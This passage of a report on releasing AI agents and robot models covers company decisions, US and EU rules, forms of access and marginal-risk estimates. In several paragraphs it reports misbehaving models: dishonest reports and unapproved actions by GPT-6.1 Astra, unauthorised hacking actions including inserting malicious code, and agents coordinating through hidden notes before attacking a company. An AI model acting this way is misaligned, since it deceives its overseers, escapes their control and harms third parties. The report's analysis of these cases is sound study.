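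OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, first for a limited set of organisations and within days for paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Critical rating delayed the release by weeks and led to tighter limits on advanced hacking work. The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot of room for judgement, and everyone who makes that judgement works for OpenAI or sits on its board. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

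Anthropic's policy also relies on judgement. Earlier versions tied each capability threshold to a set of required protections. The version in force since February 2026 still requires the company to say which thresholds a model has crossed, but it puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, and a company officer makes the final determination. Mythos Preview reached the top of many concrete tests, so they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic had to rely more on trends and on staff impressions, which it described as inherently subjective.

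Neither of the year's two best-known decisions to withhold a model resulted from these thresholds. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without being obliged to. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was dishonest and exceeded its instructions, but the categories tracked in OpenAI's system cards are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Written rules are therefore a minimum, and a developer also has to be willing to stop a model that passes them.

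Anthropic and OpenAI now also test a model before their own staff use it widely. Anthropic held back an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours while it checked whether the model might damage internal systems. At OpenAI, an alignment test can now block internal use of Astra-class models. A robotics laboratory has an even stronger reason to run such tests, because its staff will be the first people near the robot.

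### Do companies withhold models for publicity?

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors how capable the model is. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to sell shares to the public soon. Critics can also argue that the terms for Mythos Preview were good for business. Its partners include some of the world's largest software companies, and free credits let them build the model into their work before they had to pay for it. Anthropic then charged two and a half times as much for output as it later did for Fable 5.1. Anthropic may also have lacked the capacity to serve everyone, since early leaks described a model that needed much more computing power than Claude Opus, but it didn't give that as a reason. Critics are more suspicious because OpenAI released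 GPT-2 in full within a year of warning about it.

Defenders of these decisions can point to evidence from people who gain nothing from the publicity. The maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg fixed real flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. In one, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of these actions came from Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, so they support concern about this class of model more than they support the April decision on Mythos Preview.

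Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes how Anthropic's warning about Mythos became public by accident, in a leaked blog post, before the company had announced the model. Anthropic had written the post for publication, so the leak doesn't show whether the company privately believed the warning.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as publicity, because OpenAI gave up a launch and said publicly that its newest model was less honest than the one before. OpenAI did have a reputation to repair. Fortune (2026) reported that before the company's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, they had left each other notes for months on a message board that staff didn't know about. A cancelled launch might reassure customers after that, but it was a large sacrifice to make for that purpose.

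Caution and commercial interest both favoured limiting Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, so the decision can't show which mattered more. The two mostly conflicted in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes the safety explanation more credible there. Someone judging a similar decision about a robot model will learn more from test results that outsiders have checked than from arguments about motive.

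Another objection applies even if the companies are sincere. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. If only the companies decide, the public depends on the least cautious of them, and their judgments can differ. During the same summer, OpenAI paused some of its work while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue.

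### The United States

The US government began to intervene in releases in June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government gets access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had come out three days earlier. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Companies may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request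 after seeing the government force a competitor to withdraw its best models.

There is a good case for involving the government, because it has intelligence about likely attackers that companies lack and doesn't lose sales when a launch slips. But The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers can't prepare for an objection if they don't know which test results will lead to one. Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats all companies alike.

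The Commerce Department's order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. A bill in Congress depends on the same kind of control. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to an article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who supports the bill. Developers have no such control over weights that others have downloaded, so a government can prevent misuse of an open-weight agent through its developer only before the weights are published.

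### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models duties that depend on the type of model, but it doesn't require them to get permission before release. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to its market and fine their developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Robots also come under separate rules for machines.

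| What the rules cover | How to recognise it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | As a guide, more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| General-purpose model with open weights | A free and open-source licence, with weights and architecture public | The copyright policy and the summary, but not most of the documentation |
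| Model with "systemic risk", open or closed | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | All of the duties in the first row, plus safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Robot or other machine | Sold or put into use in the EU | Safety requirements, and in some cases an assessment by an outside body |

A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify for the open-weight exemption, even if anyone can download the weights.

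Gato, the best-known generalist agent, took about 3.7 × 10^21 operations to train, a twenty-seventh of the figure in the EU's guidance. It would therefore probably not count as a general-purpose model, and DeepMind could have published its weights in the EU without taking on the duties that apply to such models. Training computation is a reasonable guide to whether a language model might help someone build a weapon, but a poor guide to whether a robot might injure someone.

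Fine-tuning is also unlikely to bring a model under these rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Adapting a model to a new robot with 200 examples takes a tiny fraction of that.

The rules for machines address the actual danger more directly. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside assessment when a machine relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. A learned model performs a safety function if a robot depends on it to stop when a person approaches. If a conventional controller stops the robot and the model only plans its movements, the robot may not need the assessment. It is also debatable whether a network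 with fixed weights counts as self-evolving, though the term fits an agent that keeps training on its own attempts, as SIMA 2 did in ASKA, much better.

The AI Act sets further requirements for AI built into regulated products, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as August 2028. A developer could therefore publish a small robot model with little scrutiny and leave most of the legal responsibility to whoever builds it into a machine.

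Companies have responded to these laws by publishing compliance documents separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices meet EU and California requirements, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers the company's own rules, which are sometimes stricter. An assessor should ask which of the two documents a safety claim refers to.

### What carries over to robots

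GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults, making false reports and using unapproved tools, would be worse in a robot. A robot may report that it turned off a stove that is still on, or pick up a kitchen knife without approval. Robot developers can adapt these tests by comparing the robot's reports with camera recordings and counting the actions that nobody asked for.

The thresholds in company frameworks are much less useful for robots. For legal purposes, Anthropic defines a catastrophic risk as large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage. A household robot could injure a person every week without coming near either figure, and injury by a robot is not one of OpenAI's tracked categories. A robot developer has to set its own thresholds, such as a maximum rate of harmful events in trials with people present, before seeing the results.

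Delaying the release of a model that can control robots also achieves less. Anthropic's partners could use their head start to repair software, and a repair written once can protect millions of computers. Robot makers have no similar repair to protect people's hands. They could use the time to add force limits and emergency stops to new machines, but adding them to machines already in use would be much harder.

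Removing dangerous skills from the training data is also likely to be less effective than developers hope. A robot that has never seen a knife used as a weapon can still learn similar movements by chopping carrots. Moonshot's result suggests that general skill makes up for much of what a developer leaves out of the data.

A company can release a robot controller without intending to. The safeguards in *Path to Astra* deal with hacking and unauthorised actions on computers. But GPT-6 Astra can also control a robot arm, and it caused harm in some of RoboRisk's simulated runs. Companies that sell general-purpose models should therefore run physical safety tests even if they have never built a robot.

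## Choosing who gets access

A company has several options between publishing everything about an agent and publishing nothing. These options differ in who can use the agent and how much those users can learn about it, which together determine whether outsiders can check the company's claims. A company can also set different access for different parts of a system. Google DeepMind lets any developer use the reasoning model of Gemini Robotics 2 but gives the action models only to partners.

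### Six forms of access

Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, arranged release options on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The scale runs from fully closed systems, through staged release, hosted use and programming interfaces, to downloadable models and fully open systems. The more open the release, the more of the system outsiders can examine and the less control the developer has over how people use it. The table below adapts the scale to agents.

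| Form of access | Query the agent | Fine-tune it | Inspect its internals | Rerun its training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | No | No | No | No |
| Early access | Chosen partners | If the agreement allows it | Rarely | No |
| Research preview | Accepted applicants | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Paid interface | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | Only if the developer offers it as a service | No | No |
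| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, because the data is missing |
| Full release with data and code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power |

"Early access" and "research preview" mainly describe who gets access. Two partners of the same company may have very different rights, so an outside researcher should ask for the terms in writing, including whether they may publish unfavorable results.

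Researchers can learn a lot about a model by querying it, even without its weights. Zhu and colleagues measured how often GPT-6 Astra and other commercial models caused harm when controlling a robot arm this way. In RoboArena, testers ranked policies that ran on the policy developers' servers. Researchers can also give an agent a blank instruction, or send it the same image twenty times and see how much its planned movements vary. However, the developer may replace the model at any time, and then nobody can repeat the test. A developer who wants outside scrutiny should keep dated versions available.

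Researchers need to be able to fine-tune an agent to learn how it could change when others train it. For example, they could test whether a robot still stops for people after a customer has trained it to handle towels. With access to the internals, they can also trace which parts of an image or instruction affect a movement, or build on the model's internal activity, as ScaleVLA does.

Only a full release lets outsiders remove one source of data, retrain the model and see what that source contributed. OpenVLA (2024), a robot policy with 7 billion weights, comes close to a full release. Its developers published the weights and code and trained it on public robot recordings. Training took about 14 days on 64 data-centre chips, or 21,500 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, repeating it would cost about $43,000, which a well-funded university group could afford but most students could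 not.

### Keeping the model and sharing its use

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposes that developers keep a model under their control and let others use it without giving them a copy. The developer has to limit what people can do with the model and prevent them from altering it to remove those limits. Developers can't prevent such changes if people can download the weights.

Under the proposal, a developer can offer more than a chat window or a stream of robot commands. It can fine-tune a copy of the model on a customer's recordings, repeat the safety tests on that copy and only then let the customer use it. It can also run a researcher's analysis program on its own servers and return the results. These arrangements give outsiders some of the benefits of having the weights, but the developer still decides which experiments to allow.

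Formal access also doesn't guarantee that people can use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access and looks at three practical conditions: the resources needed to run a system, the skill needed to operate it, and how useful it is for a given purpose. Physical Intelligence's instructions for π0 illustrate the need for resources. Running the model takes more than 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Light fine-tuning takes more than 22.5, which a powerful gaming computer can still provide, but full fine-tuning takes more than 70. A researcher also needs a robot, or has to make do with simulation.

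Testers who work with the developer need time and information as well as access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the three separately. Someone testing a robot may learn less from a week of unlimited queries than from a month with fewer queries and a list of the tasks in the training data, because without the list the tester can't tell which tasks are new.

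### What developers chose

| Agent | Who can use it | What they receive | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato (2022) | DeepMind researchers | Internal use | Tools against harm need more research before deployment |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | A small group of academics and game developers | A limited research preview | To get feedback and understand the risks |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (2026) | Any developer | A hosted reasoning model | None for the difference from the action models |
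| Gemini Robotics 2 and On-Device 2 (2026) | Early-access partners | Action models | None for the restriction |
| π0 and π0.5 (2025) | Anyone | Weights and code | To let others experiment on their own robots |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | Anyone who accepts the licence | Weights, code and some of the training data | To speed up robot development |
| NitroGen (2026) | Anyone who accepts the licence | Weights, dataset and tests | To advance research on generalist agents |

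The SIMA Team gave the clearest explanation for limiting access to a small group of users. They wanted feedback and the views of several disciplines while they worked out the risks and how to reduce them, and they named the agent's ability to improve itself as a particular reason for caution. This fits the tests in ASKA, where SIMA 2 learned skills through practice that it had lacked at first. Limiting access lets the team see what the agent learns before many people have it.

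Google DeepMind has treated its robot models this way for more than a year. In September 2025, it offered the reasoning model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to developers through its programming interface, but gave the action model to select partners. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists the action model as a "private preview". In July 2026, Parada announced the same division for version 2. The reasoning model was available in Google AI Studio, its site for developers, and in private preview on Google's platform for businesses. Others could join a waitlist on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page to test the models.

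Parada gave no reason for the division. One plausible reason is that an action model moves a machine directly, and Google DeepMind warns applicants that it hasn't tested its models on every make of robot. Another is commercial, because an action model trained on costly robot recordings is harder for a competitor to match than a general reasoning model.

The division also offers limited protection. Google demonstrated ER 2 operating Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, through the robot's own software. In Google's tests, ER 2 directed a real action model, a simulated one and a person operating the robot by remote control. An outside developer can therefore connect the public planner to a different robot or to an open-weight action model, and that combination may not have been tested for safety.

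Google DeepMind sets access model by model, so customers should read the terms for Gemini Robotics 2.5 separately. Solaiman distinguishes between releasing a model, releasing material that helps others analyse its risks, and releasing what they need to reproduce it. Google DeepMind's open-source ASIMOV-Jailbreak test is in the second category, and researchers can use it on other models even without access to Gemini Robotics.

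Physical Intelligence gave outsiders much more access when it published π0's weights in February 2025. It called the release an experiment and warned that not every attempt to adapt the model would succeed, because it had developed π0 for its own robots. In its own work, the company had found that 1 to 20 hours of recordings were enough to fine-tune π0 for various tasks. Runway has also chosen open weights for Praxis-1.

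NVIDIA probably has a commercial motive for giving GR00T away. It sells the computers that run such models, so a free model that attracts more robot developers may increase its sales. A company whose only product is the model can't recover its costs this way.

### Why DeepMind kept Gato

Gato's paper includes a model card, a short standard description of what a model is for and where it may fail. Reed and colleagues name "DeepMind Researchers" as the primary intended users, rule out commercial and production use, and strictly prohibit military use. Researchers use the word "release" loosely, and the card calls this version the "initial release" even though nobody outside the company could use it.

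Gato's model card does not explain why DeepMind withheld the weights. The closest to a stated reason is the paper's warning that tools for preventing harm are underdeveloped. That is a good reason not to put Gato into a product, but a weaker reason to keep it from researchers, because those developing such tools need an agent to test them on.

The model card contains evidence for two further safety reasons. It acknowledges racist and sexist material in the text and image data, and reports no measures against the resulting bias beyond filtering out sexually explicit content. It also states that the designers of the robot's environment had taken the precautions against physical harm. Anyone running the weights outside DeepMind's laboratory would have lacked those precautions.

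Practical reasons are also plausible. The contributor list credits colleagues with building storage, data loading and evaluation systems for the project. DeepMind would have had to separate the agent from these systems, or rewrite parts of them, before outsiders could run it easily. Competition may have mattered too, but the paper has no evidence of that.

A simpler explanation is that DeepMind usually kept its large models private in 2022. It had not released the weights of Gopher, a language model, or Flamingo, a model for images and text, both of which Reed and colleagues named as inspirations for Gato. It did make exceptions, and in 2021 it published the code and weights of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But DeepMind may never have made a special decision to withhold Gato, and the agent probably had no hidden danger.

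### Games and recordings that belong to others

Even a developer who wants to publish everything may lack the right to do so. The SIMA Team trained and evaluated SIMA 2 on commercial games under licences that specifically covered those uses. Seven of the agent's ten training environments are such games, and they come from five studios or publishers. Before outsiders could repeat the training with the same games, Google DeepMind would need those companies' consent, or each researcher would need their own licences.

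The contract determines whether an AI developer with a licence to train on a game may also publish the resulting weights, so the developer should settle this before collecting data. An early-access group that includes game developers is easier to arrange, since some of them own the games used for training.

SIMA 2 also contains a modified Gemini Flash-Lite, so publishing its weights would mean publishing a version of a commercial model that Google sells only as a service. This alone might rule out releasing the weights, even if the agent were safe. The Open X-Embodiment researchers seem to have faced a similar problem. They published their pooled robot recordings and the weights of RT-1-X, but not those of RT-2-X, which was based on a large, unreleased Google model.

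An open base model comes with its own terms of use. π0 is built on PaliGemma, a vision-language model that Google published with a list of prohibited uses, so anyone who builds a product on π0 has to check Google's terms as well as Physical Intelligence's. Licences can also differ between versions of the same model, so permission to use one version commercially may not cover another.

Data rights explain only part of the decision about Gato. About four fifths of the text and image share of its training mixture came from four collections that DeepMind or Google had not published. But most of the mixture was control data from DeepMind's own programs, and the company had published similar recordings in a 2020 collection called RL Unplugged. It could probably have released much of Gato's control data even if it withheld the rest of the mixture.

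Partial releases can avoid some of these obstacles. A developer who trained on public videos can publish the action labels it created and a list of the videos, leaving recipients to find the footage. Some videos will disappear over time, so later researchers won't be able to repeat the training exactly. For customer recordings, a developer can publish how many hours each task contributed without releasing footage from inside customers' warehouses.

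### Staff time, competition and publication review

Every form of access creates support work for the developer. If each early-access partner needs two hours of help a week, twenty partners take up one full-time engineer. Developers who release downloadable weights don't have to approve each user, but people will still report faults and ask why a robot arm moves the wrong way. Physical Intelligence sensibly limited users' expectations by warning that π0 might not work on other robots.

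Competitors can gain from any form of access that lets them use the agent. With the weights, they can start from a model that took someone else thousands of hours of robot recordings to train. With an interface, they can record the agent's responses and train their own policy to copy them, just as Gato copied specialist programs. Terms of service can forbid this, and a developer can watch for suspicious patterns, but a competitor's usage may look much like that of a busy customer. The developer also has to pay to run the interface, although this matters little for models the size of Gato.

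Competition has also affected what companies publish about their work. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times spoke to seven current and former researchers and reported, in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. The company could delay papers on generative AI that it considered strategic by six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher doubted that the company would now release a paper like the one that introduced the transformer.

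This stricter review can't explain the decision on Gato, whose paper came out almost three years earlier and described its architecture, training mixture and many failures. It also hasn't stopped all publication about agents, since SIMA 2's technical report appeared later in 2025. But it makes access to the models more important, because when papers contain less detail, outsiders who can't query the agent have little to examine.

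### Counting only the added risk

An open robot model could injure someone, but so could the robot models that anyone can download already. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible:

Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues based their argument on the risk a model adds to what already exists. An assessor first identifies a specific threat, then works out how large the risk already is and which defences exist. Next, the assessor looks for evidence of the risk the new model would add, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and identifies the assumptions behind the answer. When the team applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not measured the added risk.

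The availability of similar models is a strong argument for releasing robot models openly. If a new model is no better at a dangerous task than π0.5, which is already widely available, withholding it does little to stop someone who wants to do that task. This argument would have applied only partly to Gato in 2022, because fewer open robot policies existed then, but Gato's only physical skill was stacking coloured blocks.

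Comparing a new model only with existing tools can hide a large total increase in risk when many developers do it in turn. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% compared with the tools available at the time. Each developer can say that its own contribution was small, but together they have raised the risk by 63% (1.05^10 = 1.63). An assessor should therefore also compare the new model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as two years earlier. It also matters whether the existing tools work, since a model that is available online but fails on most robots isn't much of an alternative.

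### Independent scrutiny against irreversibility

The best practical argument for open weights is the research outsiders have done with them. LIBERO-PRO showed that models had memorised movements, and Xu and colleagues compared the speed of 18 models. A developer is less likely to look for such results, and may not publish them if it finds them.

Early access produces less reliable scrutiny because the developer chooses the testers. Parada thanked three robot companies as partners of the Gemini Robotics team: Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. These companies know robots well and have strong reasons to want a safe model, but they also want it to succeed. A preview group needs some members who don't sell robots and whose access agreements let them publish their findings.

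Supporters of closed access can reply that Zhu and colleagues found many hazards through ordinary interfaces. This is true, and it means that a developer can't use the danger of open weights to justify complete secrecy, because it can keep the weights private and still let outsiders query the agent. But queries don't show how the agent behaves after fine-tuning, and for robots this is a large gap, since most new customers have to fine-tune.

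The argument on the other side starts from the fact that a developer can turn an interface into a download later but can't do the reverse. A delay gives time to find flaws while it is still possible to fix them for everyone. It also costs something, because researchers and customers have to wait. Let V be the value of open weights per month, s the share of that value that a preview fails to provide, t the length of the preview in months, q the chance that it reveals a serious flaw, and L the harm avoided if it does. Waiting is worthwhile when:

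q × L > s × V × t

Suppose the chance of finding a serious flaw is 10%, the harm avoided would equal 20 months of the model's value, and the preview provides half the benefit of releasing the weights. The expected harm avoided is then worth two months of the model's value, while each month of preview forgoes half a month's value, so a preview of up to four months is justified. A year is not, unless the testers keep finding new kinds of problem. The numbers are guesses, but the example shows why a developer should set an end date for a preview, since without one the release can easily be delayed indefinitely.

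Misuse deserves more weight in access decisions for agents that operate computers than for small robot policies. Someone who wants to hurt a person with a robot arm can already operate it by remote control, and still needs physical access to both the arm and the victim. Someone misusing an agent that operates computers can attack thousands of strangers at once. The same access rule would be too strict for a towel-folding policy and too loose for a model like GPT-6 Astra, even though both can control a robot. For small robot policies, accidents among well-meaning users are a more serious concern than misuse.

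### A decision about an invented robot model

Suppose a company with 80 employees has trained Heron, a fictional model that controls two-armed robots and has 4 billion weights. It can fold laundry, pack boxes and clear tables, and it can learn to control a new robot from 200 examples. The company is deciding whether to publish the weights.

It runs Heron and the best comparable open-weight model in 300 scenes that each contain a hazard, such as a hand near a knife. It counts every injury, breakage and near miss as harm.

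| Version tested | Runs with harm |
|---|---|
| Heron on the company's servers, with software that reviews each action | 1% |
| Heron's weights alone | 9% |
| Heron's weights after fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples | 20% |
| The existing open model, fine-tuned in the same way | 22% |

At first sight the marginal risk is negative, because a fine-tuned Heron is slightly safer than what people can already download. That comparison leaves out the number of robots. The company expects 1,000 robots to run Heron if it posts the weights. Half of them would otherwise use the existing open model, and half would not use any such model. Each robot performs 100 tasks a day, of which two involve a hazard. If r is Heron's harm rate in those tasks, the change in harmful events per day is:

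2 × [500 × r + 500 × (r − 0.22)]

This comes to 180 more harmful events a day if r = 0.20, and 40 fewer if r = 0.09. The break-even point is r = 0.11, so posting the weights lowers total harm only if Heron's r stays below 0.11 when customers use it. It is below 0.11 for the weights as the company trained them, but not after the fine-tuning that nearly every customer will need.

The company expects a hosted service to reach only 300 robots, since some sites have poor connections or won't send out camera images. If 100 of these switch from the existing model and 200 are new, the change is 2 × [200 × 0.01 + 100 × (0.01 − 0.22)], or 38 fewer harmful events a day. The service therefore prevents almost as much harm as the unaltered weights would, but fewer people benefit from a useful robot.

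For a fair comparison, the company should count the work the new robots do as well as the harm they cause. That benefit may outweigh the 180 events if most are dropped towels and near misses, but it won't if several are cuts and burns. The company therefore sorts its test results by severity, and finds that fine-tuning mainly weakened Heron's tendency to stop when a hand comes close.

A fifth of Heron's training recordings came from three warehouse companies. Their contracts let Heron's developer train models for its own products, but the lawyers aren't sure whether a free download counts as one. The base model's licence allows redistribution, as long as users receive its list of prohibited uses.

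On this evidence, the company should not post the weights yet, but it has no good reason to keep Heron secret. It can publish a full paper and half of its hazard scenes now, and keep the other half for later tests. It can also open a three-month preview for about twenty groups, at least half of them without a commercial interest in robots. The groups can query Heron, fine-tune copies on the company's servers and publish their findings. Each copy has to go through the hazard tests again before it controls a real arm. Two university teams can also run their own programs on the model's internals.

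During those three months, the company adds examples of stopping for people to its fine-tuning kit for customers and asks the warehouse companies for permission to post the weights. It then fine-tunes new copies with the kit and tests them in 300 fresh scenes. If harm occurs in 21 of these, the rate is 7% and its upper bound at 95% confidence is about 10%, below the limit of 11%. If the warehouse companies also agree, the company can post the weights with the kit and the reviewing software. Users may discard the kit and the software, so the company should also test a copy without them and publish its rate of harm next to the download link.

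If the rate stays near 20%, Heron should remain a hosted model. Sites that can't use a remote service could get an on-robot version under contract if their machines have force limits and emergency stops that work without Heron.

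## Rebuilding withheld agents from published work

A developer who withholds an agent's weights but publishes a detailed paper still gives other groups the method. Those groups still have to find data, train a network and solve the problems the paper leaves out, so withholding the weights mostly delays them. Whether withholding was worthwhile depends largely on how long the delay lasts and what people do in that time.

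### Gato's idea with open data

In February 2024, 21 months after Gato's paper, a team from Hugging Face and French research institutes published JAT, an agent built on the same idea as Gato but with less than a sixth as many weights. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent, which plays Atari games, moves simulated bodies and captions images with a single set of weights.

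The team couldn't use DeepMind's recordings or the specialist programs that produced them. It assembled its own expert agents, recorded them, added public text and image collections such as Wikipedia, and published all of this along with the weights. The control tasks came from Atari, BabyAI, Meta-World and MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They didn't involve a physical robot or include any of the DM Lab levels that made up 43% of Gato's control tasks.

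Training took about nine days on eight data-centre chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for Gato, the run would have cost about $3,500, compared with $49,000 for Gato's final run. Neither figure includes the cost of the expert agents.

JAT also improves on Gato's design. Gato uses many tokens for each timestep, whereas JAT uses one entry for the whole observation and one for the action. Its context therefore covers 19 times as many timesteps in Atari and more than 25 times as many in Meta-World. The team also tested something Reed and colleagues had left open, which is whether an agent learns to act better if it also learns to predict what it will observe next. The loss combines the two errors:

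L = κ · L_obs + (1 − κ) · L_act

On six tasks, the average score was 94.5% without observation prediction and 99.1% with it at κ = 0.005. At κ = 0.5, observation prediction interfered with performance.

| Domain | Gato | JAT |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| BabyAI | 93.2% (46 tasks) | 86.2% (39 tasks) |
| Meta-World | 87.0% | 62.8% |

JAT was far behind on Meta-World and never learned some of its tasks, such as basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues suspected that the agent couldn't always tell which task to do, because all the tasks have the same kinds of observations and actions. Unlike Gato, JAT was not given a demonstration as a prompt.

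The scores in the table are less comparable than they look because the two teams normalised them against different expert agents. DeepMind's normalisation values were not available, so the JAT team used its own and urged great caution in comparing the results. Its expert for the Atari game Asterix averaged about 3,700 points, while one of the best published agents scored about 999,000. An agent with 2,000 points would get roughly 50% measured against the JAT expert and 0.2% measured against the published agent.

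Later groups had less reason to copy Gato. In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024), Szot, Mazoure and colleagues started from an open vision-language model and trained it for about three days on 64 chips. They report that their agent, built mainly at Apple, outperforms Gato in many settings, and they promised to release it.

### OpenVLA against RT-2-X

Google introduced RT-2-X, a robot policy with 55 billion weights, in October 2023 but did not offer it for download. OpenVLA followed eight months later with 7 billion weights. Its developers replaced Google's private base model with Llama 2, an open language model, and two open image encoders. They didn't have to collect robot recordings because Google and its partners had already published the Open X-Embodiment collection. OpenVLA trained on 970,000 recordings from this collection, and RT-2-X on 350,000.

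For the tests, the team recreated a toy kitchen sink from one of the public datasets. It couldn't buy the original pot, so it made one out of paper. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports these success rates, which include half marks for partial success on some tasks:

| Robot | Trials per policy | OpenVLA | RT-2-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 170 | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| Google's mobile robot | 60 | 85.0% | 78.3% |

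On Google's robot, OpenVLA succeeded 51 times and RT-2-X 47 times, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenVLA's lead on the WidowX arm is too large to attribute to chance, but a fault in the training data explains part of it. Every demonstration in the WidowX dataset began with an action of all zeros, so a policy that copied the data faithfully often froze. OpenVLA's developers deleted those first steps before training. They couldn't retrain RT-2-X, so they always used its second most likely action instead, as Google's own researchers had done. They believed RT-2-X would have done better with retraining.

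RT-2-X did slightly better than OpenVLA with unfamiliar objects and instructions on the WidowX arm, scoring 15.5 out of 40 against OpenVLA's 14.5. An advantage is plausible because RT-2-X learned from more internet data and kept some of it during robot training, but a one-point difference is very weak evidence. OpenVLA also could use only one camera image at a time, was too slow for robots that need 50 commands a second, and typically succeeded in less than 90% of attempts. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, an improved fine-tuning method, OpenVLA-OFT, later raised speed and success rates and narrowed the gap to proprietary systems.

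The comparison was possible only because Google DeepMind gave the team early access to RT-2-X through an interface. The interface didn't allow fine-tuning, so nobody outside Google could find out which of the two models adapts better to a new robot.

### Open and closed robot models in 2026

By 2026, open and closed models could be tested on the same benchmarks. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these, RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks designed for policies trained on real robot recordings. A task might be to pack canned food into a bin, with the instruction worded precisely, normally or vaguely. According to the benchmark's leaderboard page, its ranking of policies correlates strongly with RoboArena's ranking from real robots.

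When Runway published the weights of Praxis-1 on 11 November, it called the model the top-performing world-action model on RoboLab-120. Runway's announcement ranks Praxis-1 first in a table of four models. On 5 December, Praxis-1 was fifth on NVIDIA's leaderboard.

| Policy | Success rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 3,000 |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | 1,200 |
| Lakeside | 51.0% | 3,000 |
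| BiMind v0.5 | 49.2% | 1,200 |
| Praxis-1 | 46.2% | 1,200 |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | 1,200 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 36.8% | 1,200 |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 1,200 |

Runway's wording is accurate because NVIDIA puts the four leaders in other categories, but a reader who saw only Runway's table would think Praxis-1 led the benchmark. Even its lead over FLUX 3 Action, the next world-action model, is uncertain, because two equally good policies would differ by that much about 10% of the time if all runs are independent. Runway also wrote that Praxis-1 outperforms every open-weight VLA. BiMind v0.5 is a VLA with a higher score, so this is true only if BiMind's weights are private or its result came later.

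AMP1 leads Praxis-1 by 40 points, but this may not be a gap between closed and open models. NVIDIA classes AMP1 and SenseNova-RoboRSI as language-model agents and gives no size for either, which is consistent with outsiders being unable to download them but doesn't prove it. AMP1 also seems to have received depth measurements, which Praxis-1 did not.

Open models were at the top of robotics leaderboards only a few months earlier. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a 2026 blog post, describes a RoboLab-120 leaderboard on which Cosmos3-Nano, from NVIDIA's own open model family, ranked first and π0.5 ranked second. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that the family also had the best policy on RoboArena at the time of writing. The blog post found no clear winner across three leaderboards and suggested that π0.5 had held up well because it learned from tens of thousands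 of hours of good robot data.

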